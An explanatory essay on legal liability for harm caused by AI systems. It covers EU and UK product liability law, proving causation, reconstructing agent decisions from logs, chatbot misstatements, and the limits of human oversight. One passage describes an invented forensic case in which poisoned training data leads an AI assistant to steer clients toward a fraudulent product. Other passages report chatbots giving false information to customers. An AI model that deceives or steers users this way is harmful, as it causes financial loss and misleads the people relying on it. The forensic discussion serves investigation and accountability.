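The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property other than property used exclusively for work. It also covers the destruction or corruption of data that is not used for work. If an AI agent deletes a family's photographs, the family may have a claim for the cost of restoring them, but a company whose files are deleted has no claim under the Directive.

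Purely financial losses, invasions of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves create liability under EU product liability law. This excludes much of the harm that AI agents could cause when they handle money. In October 2026 the American bank JPMorgan Chase warned customers that they would bear the losses if they gave an agent their login details, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). A European customer who lost savings this way would have to rely on contract, negligence or other national rules. The European Commission has withdrawn its proposal for an AI Liability Directive, which would have made some fault-based claims easier.

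#### National laws

The Directive requires member states to write its rules into national law by 9 December 2026. By late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve states had draft laws, including Germany, whose bill was in parliament. Seven, including France and Ireland, had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. The delay matters because an individual generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. Courts must interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as they can, but they may be unable to apply a presumption that national law lacks.

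The national laws will also differ. Finland plans to keep excluding the state-of-knowledge defence, as the Directive permits, so developers there will be liable even for defects that no one could have discovered. Finland and Sweden have also proposed wording that could make the presumption for difficult cases easier to obtain. Reed Smith question whether the Directive allows this, because it generally forbids states from setting stricter or more lenient rules.

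### The United Kingdom's 1987 Act

Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 implemented the EU's old directive, and its definition of a defect is similar to the new one. The obstacle for AI claims is the Act's definition of a product, which includes electricity. The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce considered whether AI might qualify on that basis, but concluded that a system does not become electricity merely because electrical signals carry its output. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) states that the Act may cover an AI-enabled smart fridge but probably does not cover standalone software.

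The distinction has little to do with safety. If the stroke software were built into a scanner, an English patient might have a product claim against the scanner's manufacturer. If the hospital used the same software over the internet, she would probably have to prove negligence. CMS's *Transposition Time* explains that Northern Ireland must also implement the new Directive, so a patient in Belfast could be better placed. In 2025 the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, announced a review of product liability that includes software and AI.

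### Meeting the target and still being defective

Suppose the stroke system detects 96 per cent of strokes, as its specification requires. The specification does not cover blurred scans, so the system labels them like any others. By the figures used earlier, sending those scans to a second reader would prevent five misses a year and cost less than the harm avoided. An American court could therefore find the system defective because the developer did not make it refer blurred scans to a person. A European court could reach the same result if it decided that the public is entitled to expect such a feature. Meeting the 96 per cent target would be relevant evidence, but a developer cannot set the legal standard by choosing its own target.

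A system can also miss a patient's clot without being defective. If the clot was too faint for any available system or radiologist to see, she would have no reasonable alternative design to propose in an American court, and a European court would probably find that the public could not expect the system to detect it. Under the Directive, courts do consider whether a product meant to prevent damage, such as a smoke alarm, failed to do so. But even if a court put a stroke detector in that category, the miss would be only one of the circumstances to consider.

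The finding about blurred scans would not show which patients deserve compensation either. The system misses 22 strokes on blurred scans each year, and the second reader would catch only five of them. Under the Directive, courts might presume that the defect caused all 22 patients' injuries unless the developer disproved it. In the United States, each patient would ordinarily have to prove that the second reader would have caught her stroke.

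## Proving that the AI system caused the harm

Suppose 22 strokes are missed on blurred scans each year, and a second reader would catch five of them in time to prevent injury. A hospital carelessly goes without the second reader, and all 22 patients sue. Each must prove on the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not, that a second reader would have prevented her injury. If the yearly totals are the only evidence, the probability that a second reader would have done so is five in 22, or 23 per cent, for each patient. All 22 therefore lose, although the hospital's carelessness injured five of them. If a second reader would have caught 12 of the strokes, the probability would be 55 per cent. A court that accepted statistics alone as proof, which many judges are reluctant to do, would then compensate all 22 patients, including ten whom the hospital's carelessness had not injured.

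The House of Lords followed this all-or-nothing rule in *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority* (1987), where a hospital took five days to diagnose a boy's hip injury. Prompt treatment would have given him a 25 per cent chance of avoiding permanent disability. The trial judge awarded a quarter of full damages, but the Lords held that he should receive nothing for the disability, because it had probably been unavoidable by the time he reached hospital.

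The trial judge's method is attractive as a deterrent because the hospital would pay for exactly the damage that a second reader would have prevented. If each missed stroke does £1 million of damage, each of the 22 patients would receive about £227,000, for a total of £5 million. But the five patients whom the hospital injured would receive less than a quarter of their losses, and the other 17 would receive money for injuries the hospital did not cause. Some American states do compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery.

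### How far the two sets of misses overlap

The but-for test depends on what the defendant did wrong. If the hospital was careless to adopt the stroke system at all, the court has to compare the system with radiologists working alone. Let *k* be the number of strokes that both would miss. The system misses 40 and the radiologists would miss 60, so *k* can be anything from 0 to 40.

| Missed by both (*k*) | Worse off with the AI (40 − *k*) | Better off with the AI (60 − *k*) | Share of the AI's misses that radiologists would have caught |
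|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 20 | 0% |
| 30 | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| 20 | 20 | 40 | 50% |
| 10 | 30 | 50 | 75% |
| 0 | 40 | 60 | 100% |

Of the 40 patients whose strokes the AI missed, it left anywhere from none to all worse off, depending on *k*, the number whose strokes radiologists would also have missed. The hospital's totals are the same in every row, so more years of totals would not show which row is correct. On statistics alone, a patient's claim succeeds only if *k* is below 20. If the AI's errors and the radiologists' errors were unrelated, *k* would average 40 × 60 / 1,000, or 2.4, and radiologists would have caught 94 per cent of the strokes that the AI missed. But a faint clot is hard for anyone to see, so *k* is probably larger.

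Only paired readings, in which radiologists read the same scans without seeing the system's answers, can settle the matter. For one patient's claim, it is most useful to give her scan to many radiologists. Her scan should be mixed with ordinary ones, and the radiologists should not know which one led to the lawsuit, because people look harder when they expect to find something. If 16 out of 20 saw the clot, the 95 per cent interval for the share of radiologists who would see it runs from 58 to 92 per cent. This is much better evidence about her case than any hospital-wide figure.

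She also has to prove that an earlier diagnosis would have saved her arm. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that a radiologist would have seen the clot and a 60 per cent chance that treatment would then have worked. The chance of both is 48 per cent, just short of the standard. Courts often decide these steps one at a time and treat each as certain once the claimant has proved it, so she might still win.

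### What an expert needs to reconstruct the event

To rerun the patient's case, an expert needs the original scan file, the version of the software, its settings (including the threshold score above which it reports a stroke) and the result it displayed. The hospital's logs should also show when the result arrived and whether a radiologist opened the scan. With the same file, version and settings, image-reading software will usually give the same answer. The expert can then change one thing, such as the threshold, and see whether the system finds the clot. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects experts to fill gaps in the evidence this way. Mills & Reeve's *UKJT issues final legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) describes experts reviewing prompts and testing different scenarios, and A&O Shearman mention simulations with different safeguards.

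The injured person seldom holds the evidence needed to prove that the AI system caused the harm. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses an invented case in which a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider has the weights (the numbers set during training) and the training data, and can trace the behaviour with high confidence to corrupted training examples. The firm has prompts and logs, which show that a suspicious document in the assistant's database does not reproduce the behaviour by itself. A regulator who sees only the outputs can establish that the assistant behaved badly but not why. A client who lost money would start with even less than the regulator, and would need a court order or the companies' cooperation to get more.

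Some of the evidence also disappears quickly. The contents of the chip's memory may last less than a second, and the context window, the full text that a model receives before it answers, is usually lost unless somebody logs it. Weights and training data last longest, but the provider normally keeps them private and may have replaced the model by the time anyone investigates. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore want a verifiable, time-stamped record that ties each output to the exact model version, settings and retrieved documents behind it. Without such a record, an expert may be testing a different model from the one that caused the harm.

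An agent's decisions are harder to reconstruct than an image reader's. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can send emails and run commands on its owner's computer. They copied the disk after each action and compared the copies. OpenClaw's transcripts recorded its messages, its commands and their results. An entry that appears in the system logs but not in the transcript may indicate tampering. But OpenClaw did not store the context window, which is the text the model was given when it chose each action. An investigator might therefore be able to prove that the agent deleted a file, but not which old note or message prompted the deletion.

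Commercial log formats have gaps too. Solozobov (2026), in *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions*, checked one sample record from each of six formats and found that the records contained between 43 and 86 per cent of the information needed to reconstruct a decision. The gap they shared was the agent's reasoning. The samples were demonstrations, not records of real incidents, so the percentages are a poor basis for ranking vendors. An investigation can sometimes continue without logs, since *Auditable Agents* (2026) reports experiments that partly recovered what agents had done and who was responsible when logs were missing.

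### Why a rerun can differ from the accident

When Gruber and Hilgert asked OpenClaw for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited a text file, even though they had fixed every condition they could. They explain that language models generate words partly at random, the context window changes as the agent's notes change, and outside services may respond differently each time.

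Restored copies of an AI system's environment can agree with each other and still differ from the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved a simulated task environment at 24 points, restored it and compared what followed with the original run. The environment's tools failed at random. The restored copies agreed with each other at all 24 points, but they differed from the original at nine points when the failure rate was 5 per cent and at 20 points when it was 20 per cent. They differed because the saved copies left out the position in the random-number sequence that determined which tools failed. When the researchers restored that position too, every rerun matched the original.

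An expert who shows a court five identical reruns therefore still has to compare them with the original record to show that they match the accident. Pakhomov and Nijkamp used a fixed script in place of an AI model, and the final results of the tasks never differed, so their experiment does not establish how often a mismatch between the reruns and the record would change an expert's conclusion.

If an exact rerun is impossible, an expert can run the case many times and compare success rates. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses a test of this kind on 62 failures by agents in a simulated online shop. An AI model reads the record of a failed task and proposes one replacement action. The software restores the shop to the moment before that step, makes the replacement and lets the original agent continue. It does this five times, and also runs five placebos that repeat the agent's original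 action. If the agent succeeds in four of the five corrected runs and one of the placebos, the correction scores 60 points rather than 80, because the agent would sometimes have recovered without it.

The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, averaged 51.3 points, though the differences between models were too small to rank them reliably. There were five failures that no model could repair. The method resembles a but-for test, although a successful correction shows only that someone could have rescued the task at that step. The original mistake may have come much earlier, and a court would still have to decide whether anyone was careless. Canale and Soulis also chose failures that agents repeated consistently, whereas a lawsuit may concern a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs.

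Shah's *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) takes a related approach, resampling one step and measuring how the range of outcomes shifts. It can also divide the effect among steps that interact. Shah validated it on synthetic cases with known answers, which differ greatly from a disputed accident.

A defendant may argue that the AI agent's own choice broke the chain of causation. According to Deka Chambers, the Taskforce compares an autonomous AI system to a child, whose deliberate acts usually do not relieve a careless adult of liability. A developer that carelessly gave an agent access to customers' accounts would therefore struggle to blame the agent for using it.

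### Explanations as evidence

Developers sometimes offer an explanation of the system's answer, such as a map of the pixels that most influenced it. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) describes a tool called REX, which finds the smallest sets of pixels sufficient to reproduce an image classifier's answer. A sufficient cause need not be a but-for cause. For example, REX might pick out a mark printed by the scanner as the cause of the system labeling a scan clear, even though blur in the scan would have produced the same label without the mark.

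Philosophers illustrate the problem with two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. The but-for test implies that Suzy's throw was not a cause. Theories of "actual causality" take account of how the events unfolded, and so give the intuitive answer that it was. They can improve an engineer's account of a failure, but they do not replace the legal test.

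A language model's account of its own reasoning is weaker evidence still. Gruber and Hilgert note that providers increasingly encrypt the full reasoning and release only summaries, and that models' accounts often omit the cues that shaped their answers. An agent's transcript has a similar weakness. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that reading it cannot show whether something caused the failure or merely happened alongside it. An explanation is most useful as a hypothesis to test. An expert who thinks the scanner's mark misled the system should erase the mark and run the system on the scan again.

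### What the EU AI Act would preserve

The EU AI Act will require developers and deployers to keep some of this evidence. Under Article 12, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require developers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 18 requires developers to keep technical documentation for ten years. Under Article 73, developers must report serious incidents and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. Medical devices have largely separate reporting rules. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

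For the stroke system, the logs might show when it read the scan and what label it gave. The Act does not require anyone to keep a working copy of the old model or a record of why the radiologist agreed with it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun observe that it also does not define a way to prove which version produced an output. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for litigation, because the EU's new product liability law gives a patient three years to sue from when she learns of the injury, the defect and who is responsible. A hospital could therefore lawfully delete its logs long before she sues. A personal assistant like OpenClaw would usually not count as high-risk, so the logging duty in Article 12 would not apply to it.

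### Legal help when proof is missing

English judges can weigh evidence in a claimant's favour if the defendant failed to make records it should have made. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), an employer had failed to measure the noise on its ships, and the Court of Appeal held that judges should view the worker's evidence of noise generously and the employer's critically. Deka Chambers report that the Taskforce would extend this approach to a developer that should have recorded a system's inputs, or a professional who should have written down why an output seemed reliable. This would help the stroke patient if the hospital had carelessly failed to log the AI's label, but not if it had kept every record it should have and the cause was still unclear.

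An older rule, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), helps to prove negligence when the accident suggests it. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a merchant's window onto a passer-by, who did not have to prove how it fell. The accident must be of a kind that seldom happens without negligence, and the defendant must have controlled whatever caused it. An ordinary missed stroke would not qualify, just as it would not qualify for the EU's presumption for obvious malfunctions. A report on another patient's brain would probably meet the first condition, but the hospital and the developer might each say that the other controlled the faulty step. Even if the rule applied, the patient would still have to show that a correct report would have saved her arm.

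According to Mishcon de Reya, material contribution can establish causation when several parties each breach a duty and contribute to one harm, but no single contribution was necessary or sufficient. *New tech, old law* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) repeats the Taskforce's example of two waste plants, one run by people and one by AI, that carelessly discharge equal amounts into a river and together push pollution over a threshold. But if neither discharge would have crossed the threshold alone, stopping either one would have prevented the harm, so both already pass the but-for test.

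Suppose a hospital treats a patient for a clot only if at least two of three readers detect it, and the readers are an AI system and two radiologists from different outside firms. All three miss a patient's clot, the radiologists through carelessness and the AI system because of a fault that its developer carelessly left in. If only one of them had detected the clot, the patient would still have gone untreated, so each defendant could say that its own mistake made no difference. The doctrine of material contribution could still make all three defendants liable. It would not help a patient whose clot was too faint for careful readers to detect, because she would have suffered the same injury without anyone's carelessness.

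The Taskforce also discusses *Fairchild* (2002), in which several employers had exposed workers to asbestos and nobody could establish scientifically whose exposure caused the cancer. The House of Lords held that an employer could be liable if its breach had materially increased the risk. The missing second reader increased the risk for all 22 patients with blurred scans, so the same rule might let all of them recover damages. An English court would probably refuse to apply it, because radiologists can reread each scan, so the limits of science do not prevent proof of causation. *Fairchild* is a closer parallel to cases where nobody can reproduce an AI agent's decision.

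Lawmakers can go further and require the defendant to disprove causation. In *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022) studied hypothetical accidents with cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in schools. They concluded that an expert could struggle to prove the cause even with the defendant's documents, training data and logs, and they support easing the claimant's burden of proof.

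How much a presumption helps depends on which causal link it covers. *On the Legal Aspects of Responsible AI* (Onitiu, Yazdanpanah and colleagues) applies the EU's abandoned AI Liability Directive to software that detects pneumonia. The directive would have let courts presume that a defendant's fault had influenced the AI's output. The patient would still have had to prove that the output led to her injury, so the overlap problem would have remained. The presumptions in the EU's new product liability law can cover the link to the injury.

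Even a full reversal of the burden of proof might not help the 22 patients. Each lost before because there was a 77 per cent chance that a second reader would also have missed her stroke, and the hospital could use the same figure in its defence. Reversal matters most when nobody has reread the scans, because the hospital then has to pay for the rereading or lose the case.

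## Dividing responsibility among developer, deployer and human supervisor

A patient who can prove that a precaution would have saved her arm still has to decide whom to sue, because several organisations may have been able to take precautions. Suppose one company makes a general image-reading model, and a second company trains it further on brain scans and sells it to the hospital as a stroke system. A patient moves in the scanner and blurs her scan. The system reports that the scan shows no stroke, a radiologist agrees after looking at it for a minute, and the hospital sends her home.

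| Party | What it knew | What it could have done | Likely position in English law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Blur makes image models less accurate in general | Trained the model on more blurred images | Probably not liable if it could not foresee this use |
| Application builder | The system missed 22 per cent of strokes on blurred scans in its own tests | Made the software refuse blurred scans | May be negligent if radiologists would struggle to notice such errors |
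| Hospital | The same figure, which was in the manual | Hired a second reader for blurred scans | Liable for its own carelessness, its staff's and probably the builder's |
| Radiologist | This scan was blurred | Looked longer or asked for another scan | Negligent only if no responsible body of radiologists would have passed the scan |

The radiologist knew least about the hazard but was the only one who saw this patient's scan. One change to the application builder's software would have protected patients in every hospital that uses the system. Under English law, if several parties are liable for the same injury, the patient can claim the full amount from any of them, but she can collect it only once. She will usually sue the hospital, which is easy to identify and able to pay, and leave it to recover money from the others.

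A hospital can also take on a developer's obligations under the EU AI Act without meaning to. Article 25 applies those obligations to a deployer that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it.

### How contracts move the loss

The builder's contract with the hospital might include a disclaimer, which excludes the builder's responsibility for certain losses, or an indemnity, which is a promise to reimburse the hospital if a patient sues. The contract will often also cap what the builder has to pay. If the patient wins £1 million and the indemnity is capped at £250,000, the hospital pays the other £750,000. The builder's own licence from the model developer may exclude medical uses, in which case the builder cannot recover its £250,000 even if a weakness in the model contributed to the miss.

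A cap also weakens the builder's reason to fix a fault. Suppose making the software refuse blurred scans would cost £400,000 and prevent one such injury. The change is worth making, but it would save the builder only £250,000. The hospital could offer to pay part of the cost if it understood the fault as well as the builder does, but it probably doesn't.

Legislation protects injured people from some of these terms. Under Britain's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business cannot exclude or limit its liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence, and terms covering other losses often have to be reasonable. The EU's new product liability law also prevents manufacturers from contracting out of their liability to injured people. Even without these laws, the builder's contract with the hospital would not bind the patient, because she is not a party to it.

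These rules protect the hospital much less. In *Thompson v T Lohan (Plant Hire)* (1987), a company hired out an excavator with a driver, whose carelessness killed a man at a quarry. The man's widow recovered damages from the hire company, which then relied on a clause making its customer responsible for the driver's mistakes. The Court of Appeal enforced the clause because the widow already had her remedy and the clause only settled which business would bear the loss. A hospital that signs a similar clause for a stroke system might have to reimburse the builder for the builder's own mistake.

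### When a hospital answers for its supplier

A business that hires a competent independent contractor is not usually liable for the contractor's negligence, but it can be if it owes a non-delegable duty. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a ten-year-old girl suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by a contractor. The Supreme Court held that the education authority could be liable for the contractor's negligence because it had charge of a vulnerable child who had no control over how it looked after her, and it had handed the contractor part of the job it had undertaken. The same reasoning applies to hospital patients.

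As Deka Chambers explain, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce applies this rule to an NHS trust's diagnostic tool because it regards diagnosis as integral to the care the trust has undertaken to provide.

A trust might answer that it bought a tool rather than hiring someone to diagnose its patients. In *Davie v New Merton Board Mills* (1959), a splinter from a badly made metal tool injured a worker's eye. The House of Lords held that his employer, which had bought the tool from a reputable supplier, was not liable for the manufacturer's carelessness. Parliament reversed that result for employees in 1969, but not for patients. The Taskforce's view is persuasive when software reads scans overnight with no radiologist on duty, because the software is then doing the job the hospital undertook to do. It is harder to defend when software only changes the order in which a radiologist reads the scans.

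According to Shoosmiths' *New tech old law part 2*, non-delegable duties are rare, and under *Woodland* the organisation is liable for harm caused by its contractor's negligence. If the developer took every reasonable precaution and the system still missed the clot, there may be no negligence for which the hospital is liable. English courts have not yet decided whether to extend the duty to that case.

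A hospital that pays the patient can try to recover money from the builder. Clyde & Co identify two routes, an indemnity in the purchase contract and the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. Under the Act, a court divides the loss as is just and equitable given each party's responsibility. If it judged the builder 60 per cent responsible for the £1 million loss, the hospital would recover £600,000. But the builder must also be liable to the patient for the same damage, so a contribution claim fails if the builder owed her no duty. The contract can also exclude contribution, and an insolvent builder cannot pay it. How much of the loss the hospital bears therefore depends largely on a contract it signs before it knows how often the system fails.

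### Who answers for a chatbot's statements

Organisations have also argued that they are not responsible for an AI system's output. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel.

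In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" and found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

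The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care, although the airline had supplied no information about the kind of chatbot it used. Finding negligence without that information may be suitable when a chatbot misstates a company's own prices, which the company can easily check. It would be much less suitable when an AI system misses a stroke, since even a carefully built system misses some. Air Canada also relied on contract terms that it never produced, so the decision does not establish whether a clear disclaimer would have protected it.

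A German regional court reached a similar conclusion about Google on 28 May 2026, treating an AI-generated search summary as the company's own statement (LG München I, 2026). When someone searched for a Munich publisher's name with the German word for "scam", the AI Overview above the search results said that the publisher was known for dubious practices. It linked the publisher to unrelated companies, and the first source it cited did not mention the publisher. The court reasoned that Google had introduced the AI and alone could influence its algorithms. It also rejected the argument that users could check the links, partly because a summary that nobody could trust would be of little use.

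The ruling is an interim injunction, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation but no damages. German law allows such orders without proof of fault. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the court suggested that a duty to check might arise only once somebody complains, but did not have to decide this because the publisher had complained twice. Google said it would appeal, according to Security Management.

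Google both developed and operated its system, so the Munich court did not have to divide responsibility between a developer and a deployer. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm had faced that problem two weeks earlier, when the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued a beauty clinic. The clinic's chatbot had described the clinic's two directors as specialists in plastic surgery, though neither held that qualification. The clinic replied that a contractor had built the chatbot using only accurate texts, and that it worked autonomously in a way nobody outside could follow.

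The Hamm court held the clinic responsible for both the chatbot and the contractor. After the complaint, the clinic had easily stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a keyword filter, and the court took this as evidence that the clinic had controlled the chatbot all along. The court ordered the clinic to stop making the claims and to pay €260 towards the association's costs. The ruling was not final in June 2026 because the court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

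Vetrugno (2026) argues in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* that German courts are converging on a rule that whoever controls a generative system is responsible for its statements. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*, the Taskforce takes a similar position for England, where businesses cannot avoid responsibility simply because a chatbot produced the false information. But the German orders did not require proof of carelessness, so they are weak authority for a negligence claim for damages. The German courts and the Taskforce agree only on whom to treat as the source of a system's statement, and a stroke patient would still have to prove the rest of her case.

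### What human oversight can achieve

Many deployers have a person review the AI system's output before making a decision. Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that the overseer must catch.

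Experiments suggest that this share can be low. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. In a 2023 experiment led by Thomas Dratsch, 27 radiologists graded mammograms after seeing suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. In the main set, 12 of the 40 suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

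Some of those mammograms may have been hard to grade even without a suggestion, so automation bias may not explain the whole difference. A 2012 review led by Kate Goddard gives a better comparison, because it pooled experiments that compared people who had advice from clinical software with people who did not. Wrong advice increased the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 11 to 44 per cent.

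In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin cites a 2016 experiment in which all 26 participants followed a robot during a simulated fire instead of leaving by a marked exit, although the robot had already malfunctioned. By the rule of three, a result from so small a sample is compatible with up to about 11 per cent of people ignoring the robot.

Attention also declines when errors are rare. Suppose the stroke system labels 48,000 scans a year clear, but 40 of them show a stroke. A radiologist checking them would find an error in at most one scan in 1,200. If a proper reading takes five minutes, checking all 48,000 would take 4,000 hours a year. A hospital that allows one minute per scan pays for only 800 hours, so it has decided in advance that most scans will not get a proper second reading, whatever its written procedure requires.

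An engineer who treated the system and the radiologist as independent checks in the safety case would forecast the earlier figure of 2.4 shared misses a year. That forecast could be far too low, because the radiologist has already seen the system's label. Only a trial of radiologists working with the system, at the speed the hospital will require, could establish by how much.

### The Tempe crash and the moral crumple zone

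Uber's fatal crash in Tempe involved the same kind of supervision. On the night of 18 March 2018, the test car's sensors detected Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road, 5.6 seconds before the car hit her. The software kept changing how it classified her. As Ryan and colleagues explain, each change erased the record of her path, so the system could not predict where she was going. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted automatic braking while its own software was driving, and relied on the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to brake in an emergency. The warning sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for Vasquez to prevent the crash.

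Vasquez had been looking at her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and named her inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment and for failing to supervise its drivers. The company had removed the second person from its test cars a few months earlier, and had underestimated how much less attention drivers pay when they rarely have to intervene. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

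The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people blame the nearest human for a failure that person could do little to prevent. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the technology and its maker. The Tempe crash fits this description only partly, because Vasquez could have watched the road, and Uber paid a settlement and received severe public criticism. But she was the only person convicted, although other people had chosen to disable the automatic braking and to leave her alone in the car.

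Fotheringham and Smith argue in *Accidental injustice* that courts in England and Wales are likely to hold clinicians solely negligent for harm caused by software defects. According to eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors*, the Medical Protection Society warns that doctors could become a "liability sink", though it has an interest because it indemnifies them. The society wants the law to treat AI tools as products, which would make developers easier to sue. In a survey of 2,093 British adults, reported in Bevan Brittan's *AI in healthcare*, 34 per cent would hold the individual clinician responsible for a problem that AI missed, 24 per cent would hold the hospital or trust responsible, and 20 per cent said responsibility should be shared.

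The financial part of this worry seems exaggerated for doctors employed by the NHS, because their trust normally pays the damages. Blame is harder to transfer, because a doctor can still face a disciplinary hearing over a scan she had one minute to read.

### Whether supervisors should remain responsible

There are good reasons to keep supervisors responsible. The radiologist is the last person who can protect this patient, and sometimes the only one who knows that the patient arrived with a drooping face. If she could never be at fault for agreeing with the system, she would have less reason to check the scan herself. The patient also trusted a doctor to use medical judgement, and a radiologist who merely passes on the software's label has not done so.

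Holding the radiologist responsible assumes that she could have done better. She needs enough time to read the scan herself. She needs to know that the system often fails on blurred images, and she needs the authority to reject its answer without a manager asking why she is slowing the department down. If she had all of these and barely glanced at an obvious clot, it is fair to hold her responsible. If the hospital withheld them, it is fairer to blame the hospital for that decision.

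Htin goes further, arguing that if a law requires people to do what they cannot reliably do, they will inevitably breach their duty. This overstates the position in negligence, where a court asks what a reasonable person could have done and would not blame a radiologist for missing a clot that no radiologist could see. She is at greater risk of being wrongly blamed when the clot looks obvious in hindsight and nobody tells the court how many scans she had to read that night.

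Htin's proposals for deployers are more useful. A deployer would be negligent if it gave someone the job of oversight without designing the work around human limits. It could make people commit to a judgement before they see the machine's answer. For example, a judge would record reasons for a sentence before seeing a risk score. A radiologist could record her own reading before the stroke system displayed its label, though this would take longer and could delay urgent treatment. Htin also wants operators to practise on cases where the system fails. A hospital could insert old scans with known missed strokes into the queue, which would keep radiologists alert and measure how many errors they catch.

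### Roles in a safety case

Engineers try to settle these matters before an accident. Ryan and colleagues propose adding a chart of responsibilities to the safety case. The first version shows each person, organisation and AI component with its tasks, such as "warning of collision" or "training safety driver". The engineers then mark how each task could go wrong, with short labels such as "late" or "insufficient", and trace who would be affected. In the Tempe example, a late warning and insufficient monitoring of the driver both increase the burden on Vasquez, so the chart shows that the design depends heavily on one person's attention.

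The charts separate several meanings of "responsible". Role responsibility means having a task to perform, causal responsibility means contributing to the outcome, and moral responsibility means having to justify one's conduct, which need not lead to blame. Legal responsibility can lead to damages or punishment. An AI system can have a task and cause harm, but it cannot be morally responsible, so a chart that gives it an essential task should also show which people have to answer for its design and use.

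Ryan and colleagues' second example, the diabetes tool described earlier, shows why a responsible person cannot always be named. Staff at many clinics had entered its training data over many years, so no individual could answer for the gaps in poorer patients' records. The engineers could still assign someone to check for those gaps before the tool reached a clinic.

A court need not follow any of these allocations. Engineers give a task to whoever can best perform it, and they often avoid blaming people so that staff will report mistakes. A court decides who must compensate the patient, and may choose an organisation that was not itself careless. Suppose the stroke system's safety case makes the radiologist responsible for catching strokes on scans labelled clear. The hospital still owes the patient its non-delegable duty, and a court could find the hospital careless for giving one radiologist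 48,000 scans to check in 800 hours. The medical director who signed as risk owner would probably owe the patient nothing personally, even though the safety case gave her the decision to accept the risk.

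## What compliance, certification and audits do in court

Suppose the developer of the stroke system meets every applicable safety rule and sells the system to an American hospital, where it misses a patient's stroke. The patient sues the developer. Depending on the rule and the state, the developer's compliance might be irrelevant, help show that it was careful, create a presumption in its favour, or end the patient's claim before trial.

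### Four effects of meeting a safety rule

Pennsylvania gives compliance no effect in some claims. In *Sullivan v. Werner Co.* (2023), a worker who fell from a mobile scaffold sued its manufacturer, which wanted to tell the jury that the design met federal workplace rules and an industry standard. The trial judge excluded this evidence, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the decision. The claim was for strict liability, which concerns how dangerous the product was, and the evidence might have led jurors to consider instead how careful the manufacturer had been.

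More often, compliance is evidence of care that the claimant can rebut. *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group* (2011) concerned English knitting workers whose hearing was damaged at noise levels below 90 decibels, the limit in an official code from 1972. The UK Supreme Court held that an ordinary employer could rely on the code until the end of the 1980s, but that two large companies that understood the danger better were liable from 1985. A developer whose own tests show that its system misses 22 per cent of strokes on blurred scans resembles those two companies, even if the relevant standard requires only overall accuracy.

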